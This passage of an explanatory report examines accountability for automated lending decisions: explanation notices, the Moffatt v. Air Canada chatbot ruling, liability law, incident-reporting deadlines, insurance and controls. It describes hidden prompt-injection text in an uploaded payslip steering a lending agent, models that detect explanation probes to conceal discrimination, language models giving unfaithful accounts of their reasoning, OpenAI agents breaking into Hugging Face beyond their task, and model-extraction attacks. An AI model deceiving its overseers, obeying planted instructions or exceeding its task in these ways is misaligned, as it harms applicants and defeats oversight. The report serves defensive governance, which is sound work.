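> We have refused your application for a loan of $8,000. The main reasons were the length of your credit history (11 months) and the number of your credit accounts (one). An automated system made this decision, using your application and a credit report. You scored 88 points and needed 100. With a two-year credit history and no other changes, you would have scored 101. We recorded your monthly income as $4,600 and your debts as $0. Please tell us if either figure is wrong. You can ask our lending review officer to reconsider. She took no part in this decision and can approve the loan. She will reply within 14 days, and if you disagree with her answer, you can complain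 to the ombudsman.

A real US notice would also need the lender's address, a standard statement about discrimination, the name of the federal agency responsible, and details of the credit report. The figures in brackets, the two-year comparison and the offer of a review go beyond what Regulation B requires. Showing the recorded income helps both the lender and the applicant, because an honest one may notice that the agent has misread her payslip.

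The lender cannot truthfully write such a letter to the shopkeeper. The best it could do is admit that it has no record of why it refused him, offer to assess a new application at no cost, and keep the figures this time.

### Air Canada's chatbot

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows what a forum can do when a company gives poor answers. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot suggested that customers could apply for the cheaper bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within a week. The airline refused because its actual policy did not allow applications after travel.

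In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and told Moffatt the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. An update might have helped later customers, but Moffatt still had no refund. Nothing in the ruling suggests that the airline looked for other passengers who had relied on the same advice.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. The airline pointed out that the chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, but it could not explain why customers should trust one part of the site more than another.

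Air Canada lost other arguments because it did not provide evidence. It relied on its contract terms but did not supply them, so the tribunal rejected that defence. It also gave no evidence of the bereavement fare, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure of about $380 per flight. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

The claim against Air Canada was for negligence, so the tribunal had to decide whether the airline had taken reasonable care. It did not need to know why the chatbot had been wrong, and the airline supplied no information about how the chatbot worked. If an attacker had altered the chatbot despite good security, Air Canada would still have had to explain the bad advice, but it might have had a better defence.

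### Arkansas's care hours

Moffatt had a screenshot and could compare it with the airline's published policy. People in Arkansas who lost home care had much less evidence, since they could see that their hours had fallen but not how the software had calculated them.

In *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (2018), the journalist Colin Lecher described a woman with cerebral palsy whose weekly care fell from 56 hours to 32. A lawsuit revealed that the supplier had installed a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes problems, and that cerebral palsy had been coded incorrectly. The state's failure to explain its decisions allowed these model errors to continue despite the many complaints that Hoffmann describes.

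An appeal would have done little good if the official who heard it had only checked that the software had run properly, because the faulty calculation would have given the same answer again. The official needed a way to question the calculation itself, such as a worked example that a nurse could compare with the patient's condition. Someone also had to look at the complaints together, because dozens of people with cerebral palsy losing care would point to a fault in how the software treats the condition, while a single case might be an exception.

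### When the stated reasons are wrong

The nurse's points are easy to read because the scoring model adds them up. Many modern models combine factors in ways nobody can read directly, so lenders use a second program to estimate which factors mattered. Two common methods, LIME and SHAP, alter an applicant's details many times and measure how the score changes. LIME fits a simple model to the results. SHAP uses Shapley values, the method used to divide the payslip loss between the hidden text and the missing check. Both give an approximation calculated after the decision, which may identify the wrong factor.

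A dishonest developer can also manipulate the result. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that discriminated by race or gender but appeared harmless under both methods. The altered files used to produce the explanations often contained unlikely combinations of details, such as a 19-year-old with a 30-year credit history. The models detected these files and gave them unbiased answers, while continuing to discriminate against real people. Because the explanations were based mostly on the altered files, they tended to give a harmless factor as the main reason.

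The experiment shows that such deception is possible, but it doesn't measure how often anyone attempts it. An honest lender has more reason to worry about ordinary inaccuracy, which it can test for. It could take a sample of 100 refusals, improve the factor named as the main reason in each by a realistic amount, and recalculate the score, then repeat this for each of the other factors. If another factor raised the score more in 30 of the 100 cases, about 660 of the month's 2,200 refusal notices would probably name the wrong main reason. Because the sample is small, the true number could be from about 480 to 870.

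Realistic changes also make the trick in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* harder, because the model is less likely to distinguish test cases from real applications. The lender should sometimes change two factors together. An applicant with heavy debts and a short credit history might be refused for either alone, so correcting only one would wrongly suggest that it had no influence on the refusal.

Language models present a different problem, because they can write a convincing account of their decisions that leaves out the real cause. If a loan officer asked the agent why it had recorded four times the borrower's income, it might reply that it had read the figure from the payslip, without mentioning the hidden instruction.

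Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested for this kind of omission in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern.

Later models that reason at length before answering did somewhat better. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to the model the lender rents.

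An admission in an agent's reasoning text can still be good evidence, as it was when OpenAI's agents wrote that breaking into Hugging Face was outside their task, but the absence of an admission proves little. The lender should base its explanations on the decision record and on tests that change one factor at a time, and treat the agent's own account as a lead to check.

### Controls for explaining and correcting decisions

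The lender first needs to name one person responsible for ensuring that every refused applicant gets an accurate answer. For military and police uses of AI, Hoffmann recommends assigning roles clearly and giving independent bodies the authority to investigate and audit decisions. A lender's decisions are less drastic, but it can use the same arrangement.

Before the lender uses a model, it should run a trial to confirm that it can give specific reasons for its decisions. Otherwise, it may not discover that the software firm cannot supply the main factors behind each score until the first applicant complains.

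An appeal needs a reviewer who can reverse the decision. The reviewer should be able to consider facts that the model did not use, such as the nurse's time in her job, and should not report to the person who set the cut-off. The lender can check whether the reviews are real by counting reversals, as it can with its loan officers.

When a review reveals a fault that affects more than one person, the lender has to look for similar past cases. On the earlier figures, the model wrongly refuses about 200 good applicants with short credit histories a month, or 1,200 over six months. Most of them will never complain, and some may assume the refusal was their own fault. The lender cannot tell which refusals were wrong, but it can write to everyone it refused mainly because of a short history and offer a new assessment that takes their employment into account. Whether it must also compensate them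 is a question of liability.

Staff should do a similar search after an attack. Once they find the white text in one payslip, they should look for the same instruction in other files. They should also reopen the cases of honest applicants whom the lender turned away on suspicion during the fraud.

An independent auditor can test whether the other controls work. She could choose refusals at random, recalculate the scores to check the stated reasons, and follow some complaints to the end. She should choose the sample herself, because the lending department might otherwise select the files with the best explanations.

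### Blame without power

Critics of naming an owner fear that organisations will use that person as a scapegoat. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared people who are blamed for a failure in a system they had little control over to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. If the lender named a junior loan officer as the owner of its agent, she could lose her job over the payslip loan even though she had no authority to change the agent's instructions.

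That danger is a reason to choose the owner more carefully. She should be senior enough to suspend the agent the same day, pay for repairs and get records from the suppliers. If she asks for a comparison of payslips with bank statements and the board refuses to fund it, the record should show who refused. An organisation can be the actor in Bovens's scheme, so the lender still has its own duty to answer after naming her.

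Even a senior owner cannot know everything the AI company changes in its language model, but she can insist on notice of updates and stop using the agent if she doesn't get it. If the lender will not give her the power to stop using the agent, the owner should be the executive who has that power.

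## Liability and incident reporting after an error or an attack

A person harmed by the lender's AI may want money as well as an explanation. Liability is the legal obligation to compensate someone for a loss. An outsider's attack alone rarely gives the lender a complete defence, even if the lender feels that it was a victim too and should not have to pay. The outcome depends on the kind of loss and on who has to prove that the lender's precautions were good enough.

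### Defective software in the EU

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they were not careless. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive it replaces still covers older ones. Until a correction in May 2026, the text said "after 9 December", which left products placed on the market that day under neither directive.

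Software counts as a product, including software used over the internet. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, and so does a company that builds a product for its own use, as the lender did with its agent. The adopted text, *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), adds in its introductory recitals that a product substantially changed by an update or continued learning is treated as newly placed on the market at the time of the change. If the software firm substantially modified its scoring model in 2027, the new directive would therefore apply to the modified model.

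A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This test concerns safety rather than accuracy, so a scoring model that is wrong about one applicant in seven is not defective on that ground alone. Courts must also consider safety-related cybersecurity requirements. A hospital pump that strangers can take over through a security flaw could be defective even if its dosing software makes no mistakes.

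Article 13 does not reduce the manufacturer's liability when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. The recitals give the example of somebody exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. Suppose the lender offers customers a budgeting app, and a criminal uses a flaw in it to erase family photographs from a customer's phone. The lender would owe the full cost of restoring them, although a court could reduce the amount if the customer had negligently failed to install a security update.

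The customer would still need to show that the software was defective. If an attacker gets into software that was as safe as anyone could expect, the directive gives the customer no claim against its manufacturer. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless national law removes that defence. The defence would be hard to use for prompt injection, which security researchers have described for years. A manufacturer that controls a product's updates cannot avoid liability by showing that a vulnerability emerged after the sale if it failed to supply the update needed to keep the product safe.

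The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. Several presumptions make this easier. A court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when required, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. According to the recitals, the second case includes products that lack legally required logging. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person need only show that a defect or its link to the damage is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption, but would struggle to do so without a decision record.

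### Whether a refused loan counts

Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation, not companies, and only for death, personal injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for work. The directive doesn't cover a wrongly refused loan, because the applicant's loss is purely economic.

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
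|---|---|---|
| The nurse pays a higher interest rate to another lender | No | Pure economic loss |
| The scoring model refuses one ethnic group too often | No | Discrimination alone does not trigger liability |
| A stranger reads customers' bank statements | No | Neither does an infringement of privacy |
| The borrower with the doctored payslip never repays | No | The lender is a company, and its loss is economic |
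| A criminal erases a customer's photographs through a flaw in the app | Yes, if the flaw made the app defective | Destruction of private data |
| A refused applicant develops a medically recognised depression | Possibly | Personal injury, but she must link it to a lack of safety in the product |

These people may have claims under other laws, which the directive leaves in place. The nurse might have one under discrimination or data protection law, and customers whose statements leaked have a stronger one under the GDPR.

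### When outsiders steal personal data

In July 2019, Bulgarian media reported that hackers had broken into the national revenue agency and published personal data online. The breach affected more than six million people. One of them, whom the court papers call VB, sued for 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared that somebody would misuse her data to blackmail, assault or even kidnap her. The agency replied that it could not be liable for a malicious attack by people who did not work for it.

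A Sofia court dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency's security was inadequate. On appeal, Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court put several questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which answered them in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21, 2023).

The GDPR requires security measures appropriate to the risk, not measures that prevent every breach, so a successful break-in does not in itself prove that security was inadequate. But the agency, as the "controller" that decides why and how to use the data, had to prove that its measures were appropriate. VB did not have to show what it had done wrong. The Court reasoned that people would otherwise lose much of their right to compensation.

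National judges must examine the measures an organisation took, not just its plans. They first identify the risks and how serious each could be, then ask whether the measures were suitable, given the available technology and its cost. An expert's report can help, but judges cannot treat it as always necessary or as sufficient by itself.

When a third party commits a breach, the organisation is exempt from liability only if it proves that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. It can do this by showing no causal link between any failure of its own and the loss.

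Suppose a hidden instruction makes the lender's agent send 300 customers' bank statements to a stranger. If the agent could open every customer's file when it needed only one, the lender would have trouble proving that its security was appropriate. It would have a better defence if the stranger had obtained the statements from the customers' own email accounts, because weak access controls on the agent would not have contributed to the loss.

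The customers may be able to claim compensation before anyone misuses the statements. According to *ECJ*, eucrim's summary of the judgment, fear of misuse can itself be compensable damage if it results from an infringement of the GDPR. The Court left the Bulgarian court to decide VB's own claim.

### Negligence in American and English law

In a negligence claim, the injured person normally has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused a loss the law recognises. Moffatt's claim against Air Canada over its chatbot was a negligence claim. An attack can weaken a claim if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, or if the defendant had done enough to prevent it.

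In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand expressed the choice of precautions as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the harm.

Suppose the lender could restrict its agent to one customer's file at a time for $5,000 a year. Without the restriction, there is a 1% chance each year that an attacker will obtain 10,000 customers' statements, at an average harm of $100 per customer. The expected annual harm is 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000, so the lender should pay for the restriction. If nobody had yet described prompt injection, a careful company might have put the chance at 0.1%. The expected harm would then have been only $1,000, and leaving the agent unrestricted would have been reasonable.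 Courts seldom have figures like these, but the example shows why precautions that were once adequate can become inadequate when a new attack is published.

Someone whose carelessness allows a criminal to cause a loss can still be liable for it. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left a house unlocked while he went to buy wallpaper, and a thief took the owner's jewellery. The decorator was liable because theft was the very thing that locking the door would have prevented. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to data. It held that an employer had to use reasonable care in storing its employees' information on internet-connected computers, and that the theft of the data by criminals did not remove that duty.

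English courts have been less receptive to negligence claims over stolen data. In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), the High Court struck out a customer's negligence claim after hackers installed malware on a retailer's tills. The court saw no need for a separate duty of care where data protection law already applied, and it held that distress short of a psychiatric illness was not enough to support a negligence claim. The customer's data protection claim survived. A lender facing the same kind of attack could therefore defeat a negligence claim in England and still be liable under data protection law.

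A negligence claim would be difficult for the nurse in either country, because courts are generally reluctant to compensate purely financial losses and a lender has no general duty to lend to anyone.

### Dividing responsibility between developer and deployer

If several companies are liable for the same damage under the EU product directive, a customer can claim the whole amount from any of them without first working out which one made the faulty part. The company that pays can then try to recover a share from the others.

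Companies can use a contract to divide the compensation between them, but not to limit what they owe the injured person. Under a special rule for small software firms, a manufacturer that builds such a firm's software into its product can agree not to recover compensation from the firm if the software proves defective. The manufacturer then bears the whole loss, because the agreement does not change the customer's rights.

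The limits in a contract can matter more than who was at fault. Suppose a mistake by the software firm costs the lender $300,000 in compensation, but their contract limits the firm's liability to one year's fees, or $60,000. The lender bears the other $240,000, even if everyone agrees that the firm was at fault.

Attacks cause further arguments because suppliers often promise only that a product will work as documented. After the payslip loan, the AI company could say that the lender had given the language model an untrusted document. The lender could reply that the model was advertised for reading documents. The contract should state which company must test for prompt injection, how soon each must report a suspected attack, and which records both will keep. It should also cover the period before anyone knows the cause, for example by splitting urgent costs equally and adjusting the shares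 later.

### The claim against Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* may help settle when a developer is liable for decisions its customers make with its software. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with a disability, says employers using Workday's hiring software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, in some cases within hours. He sued Workday, not the employers, in February 2023.

Workday maintains that it only supplies software. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue, partly on the theory that Workday could be acting as the employers' "agent", according to Financial Express' *Job application rejected at 1:30 AM*. The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* reports that she dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those based on disparate impact. Like the effects test in lending, disparate impact concerns unequal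 results and requires no proof of intent.

In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed applicants to join a collective claim for age discrimination against Workday, and more than 15,000 have done so. A further ruling in June 2026 let claims under California law go ahead, including those of people who lived and applied for jobs in other states. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, the applicants had alleged that Workday's Californian operations produced the scores and rejections. Neither ruling decides whether the software discriminated.

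In September 2026 the applicants asked the judge to let them represent much larger classes, divided by race, sex, age and disability. According to Duane Morris, they argue that Workday used the same screening design for all its customers, so a court could decide once whether it disadvantages particular groups. Workday opposed the request on 10 November. In a filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), it calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The company says two different firms built the three disputed features and that each customer decides whether and how to use them.

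Workday also asked the judge to break up the group of 15,000. If she agreed, its members could still sue individually. She had not ruled by 12 November, and a hearing on the larger classes is due in March, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026).

The same dispute could arise over the lender's scoring model. If 40 lenders used it, the points it gives for a short credit history would be the same everywhere, so evidence about them could be common to all 40. The number of people refused would depend on each lender's cut-off, so that evidence would have to come from each lender. The legal result would not carry over directly, because *Mobley* concerns employment law and Regulation B no longer recognises claims based only on unequal effects.

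### Reporting deadlines

An organisation may have to report an incident long before a court decides who should pay. The main deadlines that could affect a lender are these:

| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data breach (GDPR) | Accidental or unlawful loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware, to the data protection authority; without undue delay to the people affected if their risk is high | Since May 2018 |
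| Cybersecurity incident at a bank or other financial firm (the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, DORA) | An IT incident that meets the criteria for "major", such as the number of customers affected | First notice within 4 hours of classifying it as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware; an update within 72 hours of that notice; a final report within another month | Since January 2025 |
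| Cybersecurity incident in other important sectors (the EU's NIS2 Directive) | Severe disruption, or considerable damage to others | Early warning within 24 hours, notification within 72 hours, final report a month later | National laws were due in October 2024 |
| Cybersecurity incident at a US bank | Material disruption to its services or business, actual or likely | 36 hours after the bank determines that this has happened | Since May 2022 |
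| Serious AI incident (Article 73 of the EU AI Act) | A high-risk system leads to death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Formally since 2 August 2026, but probably 2 December 2027 for credit scoring |

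The GDPR duty to report data breaches covers errors as well as attacks, so it is a breach if the agent emails a bank statement to the wrong person by mistake. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the reporting deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches.

A credit-scoring developer probably has nothing to report under Article 73 of the EU AI Act until December 2027. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives a start date of 2 August 2026, and the EU's amending law, in force since 27 July 2026 according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), did not postpone the chapter that contains the article. But the law did postpone the high-risk rules on which Article 73 depends, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The right to an explanation in Article 86 raises the same difficulty.

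Even then, few of the lender's bad decisions would qualify. The nurse's refusal is a single mistake, and the payslip loan is too small to be serious harm to property. A scoring model that unlawfully refused people because of their ethnic origin would be a much stronger case for reporting. Paragraph 9 of *Article 73* also narrows the duty for some developers that already report under equivalent EU rules. These developers, who may include banks, only have to report breaches of fundamental rights under the article.

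The AI Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

### Reporting before the cause is known

The lender should not wait for a replay test before it reports. Suppose it learns at 9 a.m. on Monday that its agent has sent 300 bank statements to an outside address. The GDPR notice is due by 9 a.m. on Thursday, while tracing the cause could take weeks. The GDPR lets an organisation supply information in stages, and a late notice must include the reasons for the delay. A first notice could read:

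> At 9 a.m. on Monday we learned that an automated system had sent 300 customers' bank statements to an outside email address. We have disconnected the system from email and preserved its records. We do not yet know the cause. It may have been a hidden instruction in an uploaded document or an error in selecting the address. We will send our next findings by Friday.

The notice separates what the lender knows from what it suspects. If the lender declared an attack too early, it might have to withdraw the claim after finding a fault in its own software. If it described the leak as a technical error, other lenders might not look for the same hidden instruction. NIS2 allows for this uncertainty by requiring an early warning to indicate, where applicable, whether the organisation suspects a malicious act.

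Article 73 of the AI Act also allows an incomplete first report. According to Gazeta Prawna's *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI. Sam restart systemu nie wystarczy*, the developer must report once it finds a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and can add to the report later. The maximum reporting period starts on the day the developer learns of the incident, so a long investigation does not extend it. Infor's *AI popełniła poważny błąd* adds that reporting an incident is not automatically an admission of liability.

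The duty to report falls mainly on the developer, but the deployer often sees the harm first. Draft guidance published for comment in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) treats a developer that does not answer within 24 hours as unreachable. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, the deployer then takes on the developer's duties. If the lender discovered a serious incident on a Friday evening and the software firm was closed for the weekend, the lender could become responsible for the report by Saturday evening.

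The draft guidance also requires a company to tell the authorities before altering the AI system during the investigation if the change could affect later analysis, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. Disconnecting the agent from email would stop the leak without changing the agent itself. If the lender also wanted to rewrite the agent's instructions, it should first save a copy and inform the authorities.

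### Insurance for attacks and errors

Insurers usually sell cover for attacks and for professional mistakes in different policies. The wording varies, but a lender would commonly find this division:

| Policy | What it usually covers | Likely gap at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | The costs of a security breach, including investigation, notices, customers' claims and lost business | A wrong decision without any breach of security |
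| Crime | Theft, forgery and some kinds of computer fraud | Unpaid loans, which many banks' policies exclude apart from certain forgeries |
| Professional liability | Customers' claims over mistakes in the lender's services | The lender's own losses, and often claims of discrimination |
| General liability | Injury, property damage, and some claims such as defamation | Most purely financial losses |

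The cyber policy would probably cover the 300 leaked bank statements, but the payslip loan might not be covered by any of the four policies. The borrower used the ordinary upload page, so a cyber insurer could deny that a security breach occurred, and a crime insurer could treat the loss as an unpaid loan. Ordinary insurance also does not reimburse a lender for the good customers its model rejects or the bad ones it approves.

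In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI that insurers can choose to add to general liability policies. One version removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and a third applies to harm from products and completed work.

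These exclusions apply to systems that create content such as text or images. They could affect a claim that the lender's agent had defamed an applicant in an email, but probably not a claim about the scoring model, which only returns a number. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion, which applies to almost any use of AI, for policies that protect directors and cover professional mistakes. A lender whose policy includes that exclusion could also lose cover for claims about the scoring model.

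Some insurers now sell cover specifically for AI errors. Munich Re, for example, offers policies that pay if a model performs worse than an agreed standard. Such a policy needs a measurable standard, so a lender that could not estimate how often it wrongly refuses loans would struggle to insure against those errors.

The cause of an incident can determine which insurer pays, if any. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its standalone cyber policies to exclude some state-backed attacks. While the cause is still unknown, the lender should notify every insurer whose policy might apply, because an insurer notified only after the investigation may refuse the claim as late. Before renewing a policy, the lender should ask the insurer to confirm in writing whether a hidden instruction in an uploaded document counts as a security breach.

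## Assigning controls and resolving conflicts between them

An insurer, regulator or court may ask the lender to show that its controls work, so each control needs an owner and evidence. The US Treasury has released a voluntary framework for financial firms with 230 control objectives, according to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*. More than 100 financial institutions helped develop it. Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* explains that many of the controls come with an assigned owner and material for an auditor to inspect, and Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* adds that a reference guide gives examples of "effective evidence" for each control. The law firm ZwillGen points out that following those examples does not guarantee that a firm will satisfy its regulator or auditor.

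### Nine controls for the lender

A lender with two AI systems could start with nine controls, one for each combination of purpose and problem.

| | Model error | Attack | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prevention** | Validation before launch and after each update. *Owner:* head of model validation. *Evidence:* error rates for each group of applicants, including those with short credit histories | Confirmation of income by the employer or bank. *Owner:* head of security. *Evidence:* forged payslips planted by staff do not lead to loans | Decision records (shared). *Owner:* head of compliance. *Evidence:* staff can reconstruct 50 past decisions chosen at random |
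| **Detection** | Trial approvals of some refused applicants. *Owner:* head of credit analysis. *Evidence:* their repayment results, with a margin of error | A scan of uploads for hidden instructions. *Owner:* head of security. *Evidence:* the shares of planted files and honest files that it flags | An audit of refusal notices. *Owner:* internal auditor. *Evidence:* the share of sampled notices that give the true main reason |
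| **Correction** | A search for similar past refusals. *Owner:* head of lending. *Evidence:* how many people the lender contacted, reassessed and approved | The power to stop the agent (shared). *Owner:* the executive responsible for the agent. *Evidence:* a timed drill | Appeals to someone who can reverse a decision. *Owner:* lending review officer. *Evidence:* the reversal rate and the time to reply |

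Where possible, somebody other than the owner should collect the evidence.

The two controls marked "shared" apply to all three columns. Analysts use decision records to look for patterns of error, investigators use them to trace an attack, and the lender needs them to answer a complaint. But each use requires different contents. The nurse's five factor scores would be enough to explain why the lender refused her, but a replay test requires the original files. In the test of 50 past decisions, staff should therefore try to explain some and replay others.

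The power to stop the agent limits the damage from both misreadings and attacks, and gives the lender time to establish what it must tell people. But it works only if the right person can use it quickly. *An Empirical Study of Automation Gaps in LLM Serving Systems* (Ranganathan, Ma and colleagues) examined 156 severe incidents on a large platform that runs language models. Software detected 74% of them automatically, but people still did most of the work to limit the damage. These were platform incidents, not wrong loan decisions, but the lender could have the same problem. It receives about 14 applications an hour, day and night, so if an alarm sounded at midnight and nobody with authority answered until six, the agent would process another 83.

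Sharing a control saves money but concentrates risk. If a storage fault wiped the decision records, the lender would lose its evidence about errors, attacks and complaints all at once. Shared controls should therefore have more frequent tests and a backup.

### Evidence that answers a different question

Managers sometimes accept evidence that one of these problems is under control as if it covered another. An accuracy test on ordinary files does not show resistance to attack, a security certificate does not show that decisions are sound, and an explanation does not make a decision right. The lender could score the nurse on a server that has never been breached, tell her the true reason for her refusal, and still have misjudged her application.

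New York City's law on hiring software allows a similar confusion. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports that employers must disclose their use of such software and publish the results of an audit, but the law does not require them to act on the findings. An employer could publish evidence that its system is biased and keep using it. In the lender's table, the audit of refusal notices has the same weakness unless its findings lead to the search for similar cases.

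### Detailed reasons and the people who exploit them

Detailed reasons help honest applicants, but they might also help others to game the scoring model or copy it. A copy has commercial value to the software firm's rivals, and a fraudster could use one to practise without submitting applications. The review *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that attackers can sometimes extract personal data from a copied model, so a copy may also expose earlier borrowers.

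The form of an explanation affects how much it helps someone copy a model. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of detail on 30 combinations of data set and model. One was a ranking of the factors that mattered most, similar to the list of principal reasons in a US refusal notice. On average, the rankings made copies no more accurate than randomly chosen factors did. For explanations from SHAP, the difference was −0.2 percentage points, with a plausible range from −1.8 to 1.4.

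The other detail was the values at which LIME divides a factor into bands, such as incomes below $2,000 or above $5,000. Copies made using these values agreed with the original model more often, by 6.7 percentage points on average and 41 at most. But LIME normally calculates the bands from background data, not the model, so attackers with similar data could work out bands that were just as useful. The service's own bands had a clear advantage, of 5.4 points, only when the attackers' data covered a minority of the categories the model had to recognise. Withholding the bands would therefore do little to stop attackers who have similar data.

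The attackers in these tests could see the model's probabilities and knew what type of model it was. An applicant who receives one refusal notice has much less information, so the results probably overstate what someone trying to copy the model could learn from such notices.

Explanations of what would have changed the result carry more risk because attackers can use them to copy the model. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (2020) showed that attackers could make accurate copies with few queries, and that offering several different routes to approval made the copies better. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025), which uses refused credit as an example, found that such explanations also allow efficient copying of decision trees, a common type of scoring model. Magara and colleagues caution that the attack needs the closest change within a region that the attacker specifies,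 which services rarely offer.

The lender's sample notice to the nurse has a similar weakness because it gives exact scores. If each of the five factors in the scoring model has six bands, the model has 30 point values, and a rival could calculate any applicant's score from 26 well-chosen totals. The notice gives two totals, the actual 88 and the hypothetical 101, so 13 notices might be enough. The rival would need to find real people with suitably varied credit histories, which would be very hard but not impossible.

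As a compromise, the lender could keep the reasons, the recorded figures and one comparison in the letter but leave out the exact scores. The nurse would still learn that a two-year history would have been enough. The reviewer and the ombudsman could see the full calculation. The lender should send explanations only to applicants whose identity it has checked, and limit how often each can apply. Most of the tests by Magara and colleagues allowed 1,000 queries. If each person could apply three times, a rival would need 334 people to make that many queries.

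The right response to gaming depends on what the applicant changes. An applicant who pays off a debt after reading his refusal letter has become a better risk, which is what the lender wants. If he can raise his score by typing in a second phone number, the fault is the model's reliance on that number. For fraud checks, the letter can give the reason without revealing the trigger. An honest applicant who reads "We could not confirm your income" knows to send other proof, whereas a forger who reads "your stated income was more than 10% above your bank deposits" can work out how much he can overstate his income.

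### Full records and personal data

A stored payslip may contain a home address, a tax number and a bank account. The GDPR requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender to keep a consumer's application, and the information it used to judge it, for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision. For a small business such as the shopkeeper's, the period is 12 months. At 10,000 consumer applications a month, the lender would be storing 250,000 files at any time.

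Those files can leak without an attack. Iyer cites a ChatGPT bug in March 2023 that showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed payment details of about 1.2% of paying subscribers. But keeping too little information can also harm privacy. Iyer also lists losing track of where the data behind a decision came from as a privacy failure, because the organisation can then no longer tell a person which facts about her it used.

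The lender can reduce the conflict by splitting each record in two. One part would hold the model versions, factor scores, cut-off, stated reasons and the officer's name, which is enough to answer most complaints. The other would hold the encrypted original documents, which staff could open only with a second person's approval and a stated purpose. The lender would delete each part when its legal retention period ended, unless a complaint or investigation was still open.

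This arrangement would have let the lender answer the shopkeeper without opening his bank statements. But it makes fraud harder to investigate when a borrower stops paying after the originals have been deleted. The lender could keep the documents for approved loans until the loans are repaid, because it still has a reason to need them, and delete refused applicants' documents sooner.

### Urgent patches and slow validation

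When staff discover that a hidden instruction works, the security team will want to change the agent that day, but model validators may need weeks to check what else the change affects. Suppose the instruction gets 20 bad loans approved each month and the lender loses $3,000 on each. Waiting then costs about $2,000 a day. If a hasty patch wrongly refused 1% of the lender's 8,000 good applicants a month, at $1,000 in lost profit each, it would cost about $2,700 a day. This loss would also be harder to notice, because refusals produce no missed payments.

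The lender can decide whether a change needs testing first according to what the change does. Security staff could immediately remove a permission or send payslips to a loan officer, because neither step alters how the software reads a document. A change to the agent's instructions or its model would first have to pass a test on 300 stored files with known incomes. If the change caused errors in 1% of files, the test would have a 95% chance of catching at least one error. For a fault that affected one file in 1,000, the chance would be only 26%, so the validators would still need to review the change fully afterwards.

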